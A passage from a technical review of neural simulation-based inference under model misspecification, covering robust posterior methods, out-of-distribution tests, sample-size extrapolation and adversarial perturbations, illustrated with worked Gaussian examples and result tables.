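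In 2025 Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues extended the approach to regression with neural networks, for training distributions whose tails are thin enough. This comes closer to amortized inference, since a network that estimates the posterior mean is doing regression. The summaries of Schmitt and colleagues would also have roughly the Gaussian distribution that the earlier theorems assume. But the guarantees apply to learning algorithms designed for the proofs, not to an already trained inference network, and they cover a point estimate, not a full posterior. With noisy labels, the guarantees also include the joint error that weakened the bound of Ben-David and colleagues. They limit only the average error over an accepted batch, so a scientist with one unusual dataset would still need to check it.

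## The view that the training or the target should allow for a wrong model

When a dataset fails a check, the usual fallback is MCMC, which returns the nominal posterior. MCMC removes the network error, but if the simulator is wrong, the nominal posterior may be far from the truth. Some researchers therefore allow for a wrong model from the start, either by changing how they train the network or by giving it a different posterior to approximate. They disagree on what that posterior should be.

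### Five readings and a typing error

Suppose a researcher in the Gaussian example measures the same θ five times. Four readings are 0.4, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.6. The fifth is 1.1, but somebody types it as 11. The literature contains at least four answers to what the researcher should conclude about θ.

The nominal posterior treats the 11 like any other reading and is N(2.5, 0.17). Its 90% interval lies above all four good readings.

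Another candidate is the posterior for data cleaned of error. Nobody can recover 1.1 from 11, so the best the researcher can do is treat the fifth reading as missing, which gives N(0.8, 0.2).

Some statisticians aim for the parameter whose simulated data are distributed most like the real data. The result depends on how they measure the difference. KL divergence gives 3, the average of all five readings. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), with a similarity score that fades over a distance of about 1, gives 1.00, because the 11 is too far from the other readings to matter. If the dataset grew and the share of typing errors stayed the same, the nominal posterior would concentrate on 3.

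A generalized posterior replaces the likelihood with exp(−β × loss), where the loss measures how badly a parameter fits the data and β sets how much weight the data get relative to the prior. If the loss is the negative log-likelihood, this gives the tempered posterior, proportional to p(θ)p(x|θ)^β. A different loss can give outlying readings little weight, as the weighted score matching in the table does.

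| Target | Result | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal posterior | N(2.5, 0.17) | 1.83 to 3.17 |
| Posterior for cleaned data | N(0.8, 0.2) | 0.06 to 1.54 |
| Closest simulator, KL divergence | 3 | – |
| Closest simulator, MMD | 1 | – |
| Tempered posterior, β = 0.5 | N(2.14, 0.29) | 1.26 to 3.02 |
| Tempered posterior, β = 0.1 | N(1.0, 0.67) | −0.34 to 2.34 |
| Weighted score matching | N(0.75, 0.25) | −0.08 to 1.58 |

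If the 11 is a typing error, the cleaned posterior is the right target. But if the process occasionally produces very large values, the 11 is genuine, and the researcher wants the long-run average, then the reading should be kept and 3 is the better answer. The five numbers are the same in both cases, so the researcher has to choose the target using knowledge of how the data arose.

### Denoising

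Ward, Cannon and colleagues (2022) introduced an early neural method for cleaning the data, robust neural posterior estimation (RNPE), in *Robust Neural Posterior Estimation and Statistical Model Criticism*. The method assumes that the simulator produces clean summaries x, which an unknown error turns into the observed summaries y, and it infers x from y.

1. Train an ordinary inference network q(θ|x) on simulations, and a second network q(x) that gives the density of simulated summaries.
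2. Choose an error model p(y|x). Ward and colleagues standardize each summary and assume that, with probability one half, it is almost exactly right, with a Gaussian error of 0.01 standard deviations. Otherwise its error follows a Cauchy distribution, which is usually small but occasionally huge.
3. Run MCMC to draw clean summaries that are plausible under both the simulator and the error model, with probability proportional to p(y|x)q(x).
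4. Give each of these to the inference network and pool the resulting posteriors.

The pooled posterior is the average of p(θ|x) over the clean summaries x that could have produced y. Because the inference network only receives inputs that resemble its training data, it doesn't have to extrapolate. The method also estimates the probability that each summary is misspecified, which can help the modeller find what is wrong with the simulator.

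This probability is much better for detecting misspecification than for ruling it out. If a summary's simulated values are Gaussian, an observed value four standard deviations from the centre raises the probability from 50% to about 98%. But a value at the centre lowers it only to 45%, because both kinds of error explain such a value about equally well.

The result also depends on the choice of summaries. Suppose a researcher summarizes the five readings by their mean and variance. The typing error raises the variance to 20.2, which the simulator would almost never produce, so the method effectively discards the variance. The error also raises the mean to 3, which is unusual but possible, so the method moves the mean only part of the way back. The posterior mean of θ is then about 1.6, roughly halfway between the nominal answer and the cleaned one.

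Ward and colleagues tested RNPE on three tasks with deliberately wrong simulators, using 1,000 observations with known parameters for each. They report that RNPE performed well on all three, while ordinary NPE gave misleading and erratic posteriors. However, RNPE needs a new MCMC run for every dataset. They also tested noisy NPE, which adds the error to the simulations before training. This keeps inference fast, but each new error model requires training a new network.

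### Learning the error from many observations

*Robust variational neural posterior estimation for simulation-based inference* (O'Callaghan, Mandel and Gilmore, 2025) avoids both the MCMC run and the fixed error model. Its method, RVNP, first trains a network on simulations to approximate the likelihood. It then uses the real observations to fit the inference network and a third network, which gives the size of a Gaussian error that the method adds to the simulator's output. Training adjusts these two networks together to make the real observations as probable as possible, much as a variational autoencoder learns its encoder and decoder.

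The Gaussian example shows why this takes many observations. If the real noise has variance 9 but the simulator uses variance 1, measurements have variance 10 across real datasets and 2 across simulated ones. With enough real measurements, the method can estimate that the error has variance 8. At x = 4 it then returns N(0.4, 0.9), the correct posterior. But if the only observation is x = 1, the best fit has no added error, and the method returns the nominal posterior.

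O'Callaghan and colleagues found the same: RVNP was overconfident on every task they tried with a single observation. With ten or more observations, it gave reliable posteriors on two tasks, a model of tumour growth and a model of an epidemic in which some weekend cases were reported on Mondays. Noisy NPE did about as well on these two tasks, because the errors affected only one or two summary statistics.

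RVNP had a clearer advantage on a pendulum whose position was recorded every 0.075 seconds, while the simulator used an interval of 0.05 seconds. Most of the recordings looked like ordinary simulations. Noisy NPE performed poorly, but RVNP was well calibrated once it had 100 observations. The last task used real spectra of 1,053 stars from the Gaia space telescope, with independent measurements of each star's temperature, surface gravity and metal content as the reference. The version of RVNP with the same error distribution for all parameters was well calibrated with about ten or more observations, although the summaries contained little information about metal content. A variant with an extra tuning step performed poorly.

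The method relies on the prior being right. The timing error makes every pendulum seem 1.5 times as fast as it is. Suppose the prior allows frequencies between 1 and 3, all equally likely. Half of the pendulums then appear to have frequencies above 3, which shows that something is wrong. If the prior extended to 4.5, all of them would look possible and the error would be much harder to detect. O'Callaghan and colleagues point out that the method would lose its robustness on this task with a wider prior, so the advice to train more widely would do harm here.

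The method treats a prior shift as noise. Suppose the simulator is right but the parameters follow N(3, 1) instead of N(0, 1). The real measurements are then further from zero than the simulated ones, and an error model with a single variance attributes the difference to noise with variance 9. At x = 3 the posterior mean becomes 0.27. The nominal posterior mean is 1.5 and the correct one is 3, so the error model, which was meant to add robustness, makes the answer worse.

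### Weakening the likelihood

A tempered posterior needs no model of the error. When β is below 1, it reduces the influence of all the data and moves towards the prior. Until recently, researchers had to rerun a sampler for every dataset and every value of β. *Amortized Simulation-Based Inference in Generalized Bayes via Neural Posterior Estimation* (Sun, Nicholls and Lee, 2026) trains one network that takes the dataset and β and returns the tempered posterior in a single pass.

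The difficulty is finding training examples. NPE works because the simulated parameters that produced a dataset follow its nominal posterior, but for other values of β they follow the wrong distribution. Sun and colleagues propose two solutions.

The simpler solution reuses the ordinary simulations and weights each pair by r^(β−1), where r is p(x|θ)/p(x), which a classifier can estimate. They prove that minimizing the weighted NPE loss leads to the tempered posterior, and that the variance of the weights is below 1 for β between ½ and 1. The variance is less than the average squared weight, which equals the average of r^(2β−1) over pairs in which θ and x are drawn independently. Since r averages 1 over those pairs, raising it to a power between 0 and 1 cannot push the average above 1. For smaller β the bound is not guaranteed, and a few pairs may dominate the loss.

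The other solution generates new pairs of parameters and data using a random walk whose long-run distribution is proportional to p(θ)p(x|θ)^β. The walk follows a learned gradient of the log joint density. In the Gaussian example, this amounts to simulating with a noise variance of 1/β. At β = 0.1, 23% of the training measurements lie beyond ±4, compared with 0.5% in ordinary simulations. The network therefore gets more training on unusual data, but the learned gradient may be inaccurate where there were few original simulations.

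On four benchmark problems, the network came close to the tempered posteriors computed by slower reference samplers over a wide range of β. It was less accurate for extreme values of β and for posteriors with complicated shapes. These tests measure how well the network approximates its target, but they don't show whether the target is closer to the truth.

Sun and colleagues also applied the method to recordings from real neurons, using a simulator with eight parameters. The posteriors at β = 0.1, 1 and 2 were broadly similar, which they describe as stable. This stability may not be a good sign, because a tempered posterior is usually about 4.5 times as wide at β = 0.1 as at β = 2 when the data dominate the prior. If the width hardly changes, the data may barely constrain most of the parameters, or the network may not have learned to respond to β. The true parameters are unknown, so this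 experiment cannot show which explanation is right.

Tempering corrects some errors very well but handles outliers poorly. If the real noise variance is 9 and the simulator uses 1, then β = 1/9 gives exactly the correct posterior, because it turns a Gaussian likelihood with variance 1 into one with variance 9. With outliers, Bharti, Dellaporta and colleagues (2026) object in *Amortised and provably-robust simulation-based inference* that tempering weakens corrupted and uncorrupted observations equally. In the example with five readings, β = 0.1 puts the posterior mean at 1.0 only because the pull of the outlier and the pull of the prior roughly cancel. A larger outlier would raise the mean, and if the typist had entered 1.1 correctly, the mean would have been 0.34.

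### Replacing the likelihood

Bharti and colleagues give each observation its own weight. Their method, neural score-matching Bayes (NSM-Bayes), begins by training a network on simulations to approximate the likelihood of a single observation. It then replaces the log-likelihood with a loss based on the score s(x, θ), which is the derivative of log p(x|θ) with respect to x. For observations that are single numbers, each one contributes

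w(x)² s(x, θ)² + 2 d/dx [w(x)² s(x, θ)],

where w(x) is a weight between 0 and 1 that falls towards zero far from the bulk of the data. The method finds the bulk with estimates of centre and spread that outliers hardly affect. Minimizing the expected loss brings the score of the model as close as possible to the score of the real data, with the most weight on typical observations.

In the Gaussian example, s is θ − x. If every weight is 1 and β is ½, the generalized posterior equals the nominal one. The weights for the table above were 1/(1 + (x − 1)²), so the 11 has a weight of about 0.01 and almost no effect. If the 11 were 1,000, the nominal posterior mean would be 167, but the weighted one would still be 0.75.

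They measure this kind of influence by moving a small share ε of the data to an arbitrary value and calculating how fast the posterior density changes as ε increases from zero. Their robustness theorem shows that, for NSM-Bayes, this rate is bounded over all parameter values and all positions of the outlier. They also prove that it is unbounded for a posterior computed from an ordinary learned likelihood.

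A more intuitive theorem covers NSM-Bayes-conj, a special version of the method. It bounds the KL divergence between the posteriors before and after one observation is replaced with an arbitrary value. In the example, replacing 1.1 with 11 moves the nominal posterior by 8.2 nats, and the change grows with the square of the error. With the weights held fixed, the weighted posterior moves by only 0.06 nats, and a larger outlier makes no noticeable difference.

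Neither theorem guarantees that the posterior is close to the true parameter or that its intervals have the right coverage. A method that always returned the prior would satisfy both. The theorems also don't cover data with many errors at once, such as a change in every observation. They have conditions that a researcher can check after training. The weights must fall fast enough to offset the growth of the learned score. A common choice of weights does this for mixtures of Gaussians but may fall too slowly for normalizing flows.

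Bharti and colleagues tested the method on a four-parameter family of distributions that is easy to simulate but has no formula for its density. Each dataset had 100 observations, about 10 of which came from the same distribution shifted down by 50. The table gives results over 20 datasets for some of the methods they compared. The squared error is averaged over posterior samples, so a wide posterior also increases it.

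| Method | Coverage of 95% regions | Squared error | Time per dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary learned likelihood | 0% | 15.0 | 36 s |
| Learned likelihood with adjustment parameters | 0% | 3.8 | 38 s |
| Amortized cost estimation | 85% | 4.6 | 390 s |
| Scoring rules, not amortized | 80% | 4.1 | 415 s |
| NSM-Bayes | 100% | 5.5 | 163 s |
| NSM-Bayes-conj | 100% | 6.1 | 5 s |

The score-matching methods had the best coverage but not the lowest squared error, and they beat the next two methods on coverage by only three or four datasets out of 20. The speed of NSM-Bayes-conj is the stronger practical result. It needs no MCMC because it restricts the learned likelihood to a form in which a Gaussian prior leads to a Gaussian posterior with an explicit formula.

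Most of the method's remaining time goes into choosing β. It resamples the observations many times and adjusts β until the credible regions contain the best-fitting parameter, the one that minimizes the loss, at the intended rate. This can correct a posterior that is too narrow, even when the cause isn't an outlier. But under misspecification other than outliers, the best-fitting parameter may differ from the true one. Bharti and colleagues say they focused on outliers and leave other kinds of misspecification, including distribution shift, to future work.

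### Worst-case training

Distributionally robust training minimizes the worst loss over a set of distributions. In *Conservative neural posterior estimation via distributionally robust training*, Laplante, Hikida and colleagues (2026) use it to try to prevent overconfidence when a slow simulator allows only a few hundred or a few thousand training examples. They do not use it to handle a wrong simulator, although it seems directly suited to that problem.

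Their set contains every distribution within a Wasserstein distance ε of the available simulations. They prove that, for a large enough ε, it includes the full training distribution with high probability. The worst-case loss is then an upper limit on the ordinary NPE loss with unlimited simulations, which in turn limits errors in coverage. The required ε shrinks as the number of simulations grows. In practice they minimize an approximation,

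NPE loss + ε × √(average squared gradient of the loss),

where the gradient measures how fast the loss changes when the parameter or the data of a simulated pair move slightly. The penalty discourages the network from putting sharp peaks at its training examples.

The method improved coverage on several benchmarks, although one network trained on 1,024 simulations stayed slightly overconfident. It also performed best on a cosmology problem with 900 training simulations, where standard NPE was severely overconfident. But the test data in these experiments came from the same simulators as the training data. Laplante and colleagues also choose ε by validating on simulations, and they leave robustness to out-of-distribution data for future work, so the method addresses the generalization gap rather than misspecification.

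A modest ε would not incidentally protect against a shift either. In the Gaussian example with unlimited simulations and ε = 0.1, the best Gaussian posterior whose mean is proportional to x has a variance of 0.66 instead of 0.5 and almost the same mean as before. After a shift to N(3, 1), its 90% intervals have 38% coverage, compared with 32% for the nominal posterior. Coverage stays low because the wider posterior is still centred in the wrong place.

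### Training on real data without known parameters

Self-consistency training uses real observations but keeps the nominal posterior as its target. Mishra and colleagues proposed it in 2025 for data that the simulations cover poorly. If the network is exact, the importance sampling weights p(x|θ)p(θ)/q(θ|x) are the same for every θ, so the method adds the variance of their logarithm to the NPE loss. Researchers can compute this variance for a real dataset without knowing its true parameter.

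The clipped network from the earlier sections, which returns N(2, 1/2) for every measurement above 4, has a self-consistency loss of 2 at x = 6, 8 at x = 8 and 18 at x = 10. The exact nominal posterior has a loss of zero at all three. A few real measurements in this region would therefore correct an error that ordinary training barely penalizes. The method resembles generative flow networks, but it takes its extra training points from the scientist's real data. Mishra and colleagues report that it greatly improved accuracy outside the simulated range in several applications, including time series and images, even for datasets far from the unlabelled ones used in training.

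Self-consistency requires a likelihood, and a likelihood learned from the same simulations would also have to extrapolate. Even with an exact likelihood, self-consistency reduces only the network error. When the simulator is wrong, it can therefore move the answer further from the truth, as importance sampling can.

### Correcting a known prior

If the simulator is right and only the prior has changed, the undisputed correct target is the nominal posterior multiplied by the ratio of the new prior to the old one. *PriorGuide*, a method published in 2025, makes this correction for networks that generate posterior samples by diffusion, without retraining them.

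A diffusion network turns random noise into a posterior sample by removing the noise in many small steps. At each step, *PriorGuide* adds a push towards parameters that are more plausible under the new prior. The exact push depends on the prior ratio averaged over the noise-free parameters that the current noisy value could lead to. To compute this average, the method approximates the distribution of those parameters by a Gaussian and the prior ratio by a mixture of Gaussians.

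A researcher could also draw samples from the nominal posterior and weight them by the prior ratio, but for a shift from N(0, 1) to N(3, 1) the sample efficiency would be only 1.1%. Guidance is more useful because it moves the samples to where the new posterior is. It still doesn't correct the network's errors, so at x = 6 the clipped network's posterior mean would move from 2 to 3.5, when it should be 4.5.

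### Aligning simulated and real summaries

Unsupervised domain adaptation is meant for cases where nobody knows what has changed. The researcher trains the summary network on simulations and on real datasets whose parameters are unknown. An extra loss makes the two sets of summaries similar, either by reducing the MMD between them or by training the summary network to fool a classifier that is trained to distinguish them. The inference network then receives summaries similar to those from the simulations, even when the raw data differ from the simulated data.

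*Does Unsupervised Domain Adaptation Improve the Robustness of Amortized Bayesian Inference?* (Elsemüller et al., 2025) tested this approach under several kinds of misspecification, in a controlled problem and in one with high-dimensional data. Alignment worked well when the real data contained noise or other effects that the simulator left out, but it could make inference fail when the prior was wrong.

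In the Gaussian example, suppose the real measurements follow N(3, 2) and the simulated ones follow N(0, 2). A simple form of alignment subtracts 3 from every real measurement so that the two distributions match. This is right if the instrument reads 3 units too high, and the posterior mean at x = 3 is then correctly 0. If the difference instead arises because the parameters follow N(3, 1), the correct posterior mean at x = 3 is 3. Alignment still returns 0, which is worse than the nominal answer of 1.5, because the summary network has removed the difference between the real and simulated data, which under prior shift carries the information about θ.

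More real data of the same kind would not help, because both explanations predict the same distribution of measurements. Any method that uses only measurements, not just alignment, must assume which explanation is correct. The error model of O'Callaghan and colleagues attributed a prior shift to noise for the same reason. A few real measurements with independently known parameters would show which explanation is correct, since the instrument error would appear as a constant difference of 3 between measurement and parameter. Wehenkel and colleagues use such a calibration set to correct posteriors, but O'Callaghan and colleagues note that in many applications no reliable set exists.

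## What out-of-distribution tests have found

Few theorems cover trained networks on shifted data, so much of what researchers know comes from experiments. In an out-of-distribution test, researchers give a trained network datasets from a new distribution and measure how far its posteriors are from a reference. The result depends on how they build the test, and even a perfect score applies only to the shift they tested.

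### How to build a test

The clipped network returns the exact posterior for measurements between −4 and 4 and stops adjusting its answer beyond that range. One could test it under a new prior as follows.

1. Freeze the trained network, so that the test results cannot influence it.
2. Draw parameters from the new prior, say N(3, 1), and simulate a dataset from each.
3. Compute a reference posterior for every dataset, from a formula or with a long MCMC run.
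4. Measure the distance between the reference and the network's posterior.

Comparing a network's output with the nominal posterior measures only the network error. Comparing it with the true parameters also measures the model error, so even a perfect inference network would fail such a test when the simulator is wrong.

Real data usually come without a reference posterior, so researchers often measure how well the model predicts held-out data, but good predictions do not guarantee good estimates. Huang and colleagues applied their network for borrowing information between patient groups to data from an Alzheimer's study. They found that a mismatch between the groups can shift the estimate away from its target even when the model distinguishes well between patients.

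Many tests measure distance with a classifier two-sample test (C2ST). The score is a classifier's accuracy at telling samples of the network's posterior from samples of the reference, so 0.5 means the classifier can only guess and 1 means it is always right. The score is easy to compute from samples, but all large errors score close to 1. For the clipped network, the best possible classifier would score 0.76 at x = 6, 0.98 at x = 10 and practically 1 at x = 20, while the KL error rises from 1 to 9 to 64 nats.

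Tests also need shifts of several sizes, including small ones. If accuracy has already collapsed at the smallest shift tested, the test shows that the network fails, but not the size of shift at which it starts to fail.

Researchers should decide which shifts to test before they tune the network, and should not use the test results for tuning. Otherwise they may choose a network because it happens to do well on these particular shifts.

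### What a pass certifies

Suppose a network has no failures on 300 datasets drawn independently from one shifted distribution. If its true failure rate is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. This falls to 5% at p = 0.01, so the test bounds the failure rate at about 1% with 95% confidence. With 50 datasets the bound is 5.8%, and with 10 it is 26%.

The bound applies only to the distribution that produced the test data. If an error above 1 nat counts as a failure, the clipped network fails on measurements beyond ±6. When the deployment parameters follow N(1, 1), only 0.02% of measurements are failures, and the network passes a test of 300 datasets 94% of the time. When they follow N(6, 1), half of the measurements are failures, so passing the test under the smaller shift does not limit the failure rate under the larger one.

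Tuning on the test also invalidates the calculation. A network with a failure rate of 1% has a 5% chance of passing. If a researcher tries 20 such networks and their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 63%.

### Misspecified simulators

In 2022, while several groups were developing methods for misspecified simulators, Cannon, Ward and Schmon ran what they describe as the first systematic benchmark of how the standard methods fail on them, published as *Investigating the Impact of Model Misspecification in Neural Simulation-based Inference*. They tested networks that learn the posterior, the likelihood, or the ratio of the likelihood to the evidence. They simulated 50 datasets from each of three models, then tested the networks on each dataset undistorted and at four increasing levels of distortion.

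The test used the nominal posterior for the distorted data as its reference. It measured how much of that posterior's probability fell inside the network's credible regions, averaged over the datasets. A perfect network scores 90% for its 90% regions whatever the distortion, so the test isolates the network's error.

In the simplest model, each dataset contains 100 measurements of θ with noise variance 1, and the networks receive their mean and standard deviation. As Cannon and colleagues added more noise to the data, the networks generally became less conservative, and networks trained in the same way disagreed more with one another. In one example, where the real standard deviation was about 2.2 instead of 1, NPE and the learned likelihood gave posteriors that covered entirely separate ranges of θ. Networks retrained with new random seeds lost similar amounts of accuracy, but their errors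 were unpredictable, so subtracting a fixed bias could not have corrected them.

All the networks did worse with the two summaries than with the 100 raw measurements. Under the simulator, the mean already contains all the information about θ, so the standard deviation adds none, and it becomes an unfamiliar input when the simulator's noise is wrong. This agrees with what Schmitt and colleagues later found, that extra summaries can both reveal misspecification and make the network less accurate.

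The second model describes financial returns whose volatility changes over time. Cannon and colleagues simulated a market shock by multiplying 16 consecutive returns out of 100 by 5, 10, 15 or 20. No method gave satisfactory results at all four levels. In the third model, which has five parameters and a posterior with several peaks, the networks also became more overconfident and more variable.

None of the remedies tested worked everywhere. Averaging several networks helped in most settings, but sometimes the average was less conservative than its best member. Sharpness-aware minimization looks for network weights where small changes barely increase the training loss. It helped NPE in the Gaussian model but not in the third model, and the other two kinds of network showed roughly the reverse pattern. ABC stayed conservative at every level in the Gaussian model and was only slightly overconfident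 at the highest level in the third, but it did poorly on financial returns. Overly wide posteriors score well on this measure, so ABC's good results show that it was cautious but don't establish that it was accurate.

Training on more simulations helped somewhat. In the Gaussian model with summaries, Cannon and colleagues marked 12 of 30 combinations of method and noise level as unusable with 1,000 training simulations, 6 with 10,000 and none with 100,000. But the networks trained on 100,000 simulations still became overconfident and unpredictable.

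The benchmark's distortions seem too large to call relatively innocuous, as the paper does. In the Gaussian model, the standard deviation of 100 simulated measurements averages about 1 and itself has a standard deviation of about 0.07. The smallest distortion raises it to about 1.41, nearly 6 standard deviations above average, and the largest puts it 44 above. In the third model, the distortion adds noise with a standard deviation of at least 100 to points that the simulator rarely places more than 30 from zero. The benchmark is strong evidence that all the common methods fail under gross misspecification, but it gives little information about mild misspecification, which scientists with a carefully built simulator are more likely to face.

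### Which training objectives held up

In *Amortized In-Context Bayesian Posterior Estimation*, Mittal, Bracher and colleagues (2025) compared the NPE objective, often called forward KL, with the reverse KL objective used in variational autoencoders. Training with reverse KL draws parameters from the network's own posterior and scores them with prior times likelihood. It needs a likelihood but no true parameters, so the training datasets can come from anywhere.

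The networks read a dataset of inputs and outputs and return a posterior over the parameters of a regression model. In the misspecification test, the assumed model was a small nonlinear neural network with unknown weights, but the data came from either a straight-line relationship or a Gaussian process, which generates random smooth curves. The table gives the squared prediction error for networks that represent the posterior with a normalizing flow.

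| Source of the test data | Forward KL, simulated training data | Reverse KL, simulated training data | Reverse KL, training data from the test source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 7.949 | 0.347 | 0.346 |
| Gaussian process | 8.557 | 0.120 | 0.055 |

Reverse KL did far better, mainly for reasons other than the shift. On one-dimensional nonlinear regression without any shift, the best architecture, a transformer, already had an error of 16.1 with forward KL and 0.39 with reverse KL. The likely cause is that the posterior over a neural network's weights has many equivalent peaks, because reordering the hidden units changes the weights but not the predictions. An inference model trained with forward KL tends to cover all the peaks, so it also gives probability to the regions between them, where predictions are bad. Reverse KL allows the model to settle on one peak, which is enough to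 predict well.

The comparison looks different when measured by distance to the posterior. Mittal and colleagues computed the squared Wasserstein distance to MCMC samples on data without a distribution shift. For one-dimensional regression, the distance was 11.08 for forward KL, 11.21 for reverse KL and 11.21 for samples from the prior. The reverse KL network, which had predicted well, was therefore no closer to the posterior than the prior was. This reference is imperfect because MCMC may have missed peaks. But on a mixture of two Gaussians, where the posterior has only two equivalent peaks, forward KL was clearly better, with a distance of 1.20 against 3.00 for reverse KL.

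Networks trained only on simulations were also tested on real tables from OpenML, a public collection of datasets. For linear regression, the transformer's error was 9.6 with forward KL, 7.5 with reverse KL and 23.5 for parameters drawn from the prior. For nonlinear classification, accuracy was 62%, 78% and 51%, respectively. Forward KL did better with a recurrent network on linear classification, reaching 76% accuracy against 66% for reverse KL. Reverse KL is the better choice for most of these prediction tasks when a likelihood is available, but the experiments do not show that its posteriors are more accurate under a shift.

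The last column of the misspecification table shows results for networks trained on data from the deployment source. This training halved the error for the Gaussian process and made no difference for the linear model. The deployment data is no longer out-of-distribution for these networks, so the result supports including unlabelled real data in training but is not evidence that the networks generalize beyond their training data.

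### More observations than in training

Changing only the number of observations tests the network alone. The prior and the simulator stay correct, so the nominal posterior is still the right answer and any error comes from the network. Sun, Fang and Nicholls (2026), in *Sample-Size Extrapolation in Simulation-Based Inference via Statistical Scaling*, trained networks on datasets of 5 to 20 observations and tested them on up to 100. They used 400 test datasets of each size and kept sizes above 20 out of all tuning, early stopping and calibration.

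An ordinary network receives the dataset and its size, and must learn from examples how the posterior should change as the size grows. On the simplest test problem, a flow-based network's posterior was 6% too wide with 20 observations and 53% too wide with 100. The posterior for 100 observations was about as wide as the correct posterior for 42, so the network kept narrowing its posterior beyond the training range, but too slowly.

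Their remedy is to build in what statistical theory already says about large datasets. In regular problems, the posterior becomes approximately Gaussian and its width shrinks like 1/√n. Their method therefore works with the rescaled parameter

z = √n (θ − c),

where c is an estimate of θ from an ordinary statistical method, such as the sample mean, plus a small learned correction of order 1/√n. The network learns the distribution of z, and the formula converts it back to θ.

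In the Gaussian example, an ordinary network would have to reduce its variance from 1/21 at n = 20 to 1/101 at n = 100. If c is the sample mean, the variance of z is n/(n + 1), which only changes from 0.95 to 0.99, so the network has almost nothing to extrapolate.

The table compares the ordinary flow-based network with the structured version on all six problems. Coverage is for nominal 95% regions.

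| Problem | Ordinary, C2ST at n = 20 | Ordinary, C2ST at n = 100 | Ordinary, coverage at n = 100 | Structured, C2ST at n = 20 | Structured, C2ST at n = 100 | Structured, coverage at n = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 0.58 | 0.87 | 100% | 0.51 | 0.56 | 93% |
| Gaussian, uniform prior | 0.62 | 0.92 | 99% | 0.59 | 0.56 | 94% |
| Gaussian mixture | 0.89 | 0.95 | 86% | 0.52 | 0.51 | 93% |
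| Binary regression | 0.99 | 1.00 | 91% | 0.64 | 0.65 | 95% |
| Epidemic | 0.79 | 0.96 | 38% | 0.56 | 0.74 | 76% |
| Predator and prey | 0.98 | 1.00 | 56% | 0.66 | 0.76 | 66% |

The structured network was much closer to the reference on every problem. Part of its advantage is unrelated to extrapolation, since the ordinary network already performed poorly at n = 20 on several problems. Coverage alone is a weak measure. In the table, the ordinary network had 91% coverage on binary regression at n = 100, although its posterior was six times too wide.

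Building in only the rate at which the posterior narrows can reduce coverage. Sun and colleagues tested a version that imposes the factor √n but still learns the centre c from data. As the posterior narrows, a fixed error in the centre grows relative to the posterior's width, by a factor of 2.2 from 20 to 100 observations. On binary regression, this version's coverage fell from 82% at n = 20 to 6% at n = 100, while a comparable ordinary network had 88%. The ordinary network's centre was also misplaced, but its posterior was too wide, which partly compensated for the error.

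Tuning the ordinary networks and tripling their training steps narrowed the gap between them and the structured networks within the training range on four problems, but the structured networks stayed ahead beyond that range on all six. They also stayed ahead on the epidemic problem when training used up to 80 observations and testing used 400. On three problems, replacing the learned centre with the statistical estimate alone gave results that were as good or slightly better, so most of the improvement comes from classical statistics rather than from what the network learned.

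The remedy depends on knowing how fast the posterior narrows as the number of observations, n, grows. If the observations are uniform between 0 and θ, its width shrinks like 1/n. Imposing 1/√n instead should make the posterior too wide by a factor of 1.58 at n = 50 and 2.24 at n = 100, and the measured factors were 1.56 and 2.21. The method also fails when the posterior keeps several separate peaks, because no single centre describes them. Some problems require a numerical search for c on every dataset, which loses some of the speed gained by amortization.

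Evidence from real data is more modest. Sun and colleagues estimated mutation and population growth rates from sections of human chromosome 22. With more data, the structured posteriors converged on the estimate from the whole dataset, but this comparison favours the structured method because its posteriors are centred using the same kind of estimate. On predictions for held-out sections, a test that does not favour the method, the structured network only matched the best ordinary network.

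### A known change in the prior

*PriorGuide*, described in the previous section, corrects a diffusion network for a known new prior. *Guidance for Prior Change via Density Ratio Estimation* (2026) introduces a variant that learns the density ratio it needs, and tests it on five problems with data both inside and outside the training distribution. On data outside the training distribution, the variant had a C2ST score of about 0.58 on a six-dimensional Gaussian problem and 0.54 on a time series, compared with 0.69 and 0.65 for *PriorGuide*.

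These scores show that a correction can work under a prior shift when the new prior is known. But the test used only 10 observations for each problem and regime, so even if none had failed, the failure rate could be as high as 26%.

### Adversarial perturbations

The tests so far choose a shift and measure its effect. Gloeckler, Deistler and Macke (2023), in *Adversarial robustness of amortized Bayesian inference*, instead search for the small change to a dataset that most distorts the network's posterior. For a dataset x and a limit ε, they look for the perturbation δ that maximizes

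KL(q(θ|x)‖q(θ|x + δ)), with δ no larger than ε.

The search starts from the dataset, repeatedly moves in the direction that increases the divergence fastest, and scales the perturbation back whenever it exceeds the limit. The control was random noise of the same size.

On five of six problems, the targeted changes shifted the posterior by several orders of magnitude more than random noise did, measured by KL divergence. Many of these changes were barely visible. In a model of a neuron, the original recording contained one voltage spike, but simulations from the posterior for the altered recording contained two. With larger changes, the networks produced narrow posteriors around the wrong parameters, and their coverage fell.

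Geometry explains part of the difference between targeted and random changes. Suppose a posterior mean depends equally on 1,000 data points. The effects of a random perturbation mostly cancel out, while a targeted one of the same size pushes every point in the direction that moves the mean. The targeted change moves the mean about 32 times as far, and the KL divergence, which grows with the square of the movement, is about 1,000 times as large. An exact posterior would show the same gap, so the gap alone does not prove that the network is wrong.

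Gloeckler and colleagues found evidence that altering the data can make an amortized network return the wrong posterior. Data simulated from the network's distorted posteriors matched neither the original nor the altered data, whereas data simulated from the exact posterior for the altered data should match the altered data. On some problems, they also compared the network with MCMC on the altered data and found the network inaccurate. The harmful changes differed between networks trained on the same simulator, which suggests that they exploit weaknesses specific to each network.

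Their defence adds β times the trace of the Fisher information to the NPE loss. The Fisher information measures how fast the network's posterior changes with the data, so training favours posteriors that vary smoothly. In the Gaussian example, the network that minimises the penalised loss returns the exact posterior for a noise variance of 1 + 2β. With β = 1, that posterior is N(x/4, 3/4) instead of N(x/2, 1/2). The penalty makes the posterior wider and less responsive to the data, much like tempering.

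The defence made all six networks much harder to distort, usually with a small loss of accuracy on clean data. It also worked on a simulator of a crab's nervous system with 31 parameters. The posteriors were too wide, and training took about four times as long. Averaging several networks or training on noisy data barely helped.

The same smoothing can be harmful under other shifts. After the prior shifts to N(3, 1), the defended network with β = 1 returns a posterior mean of 0.75 at x = 3, which is further from the correct value of 3 than the nominal value of 1.5.

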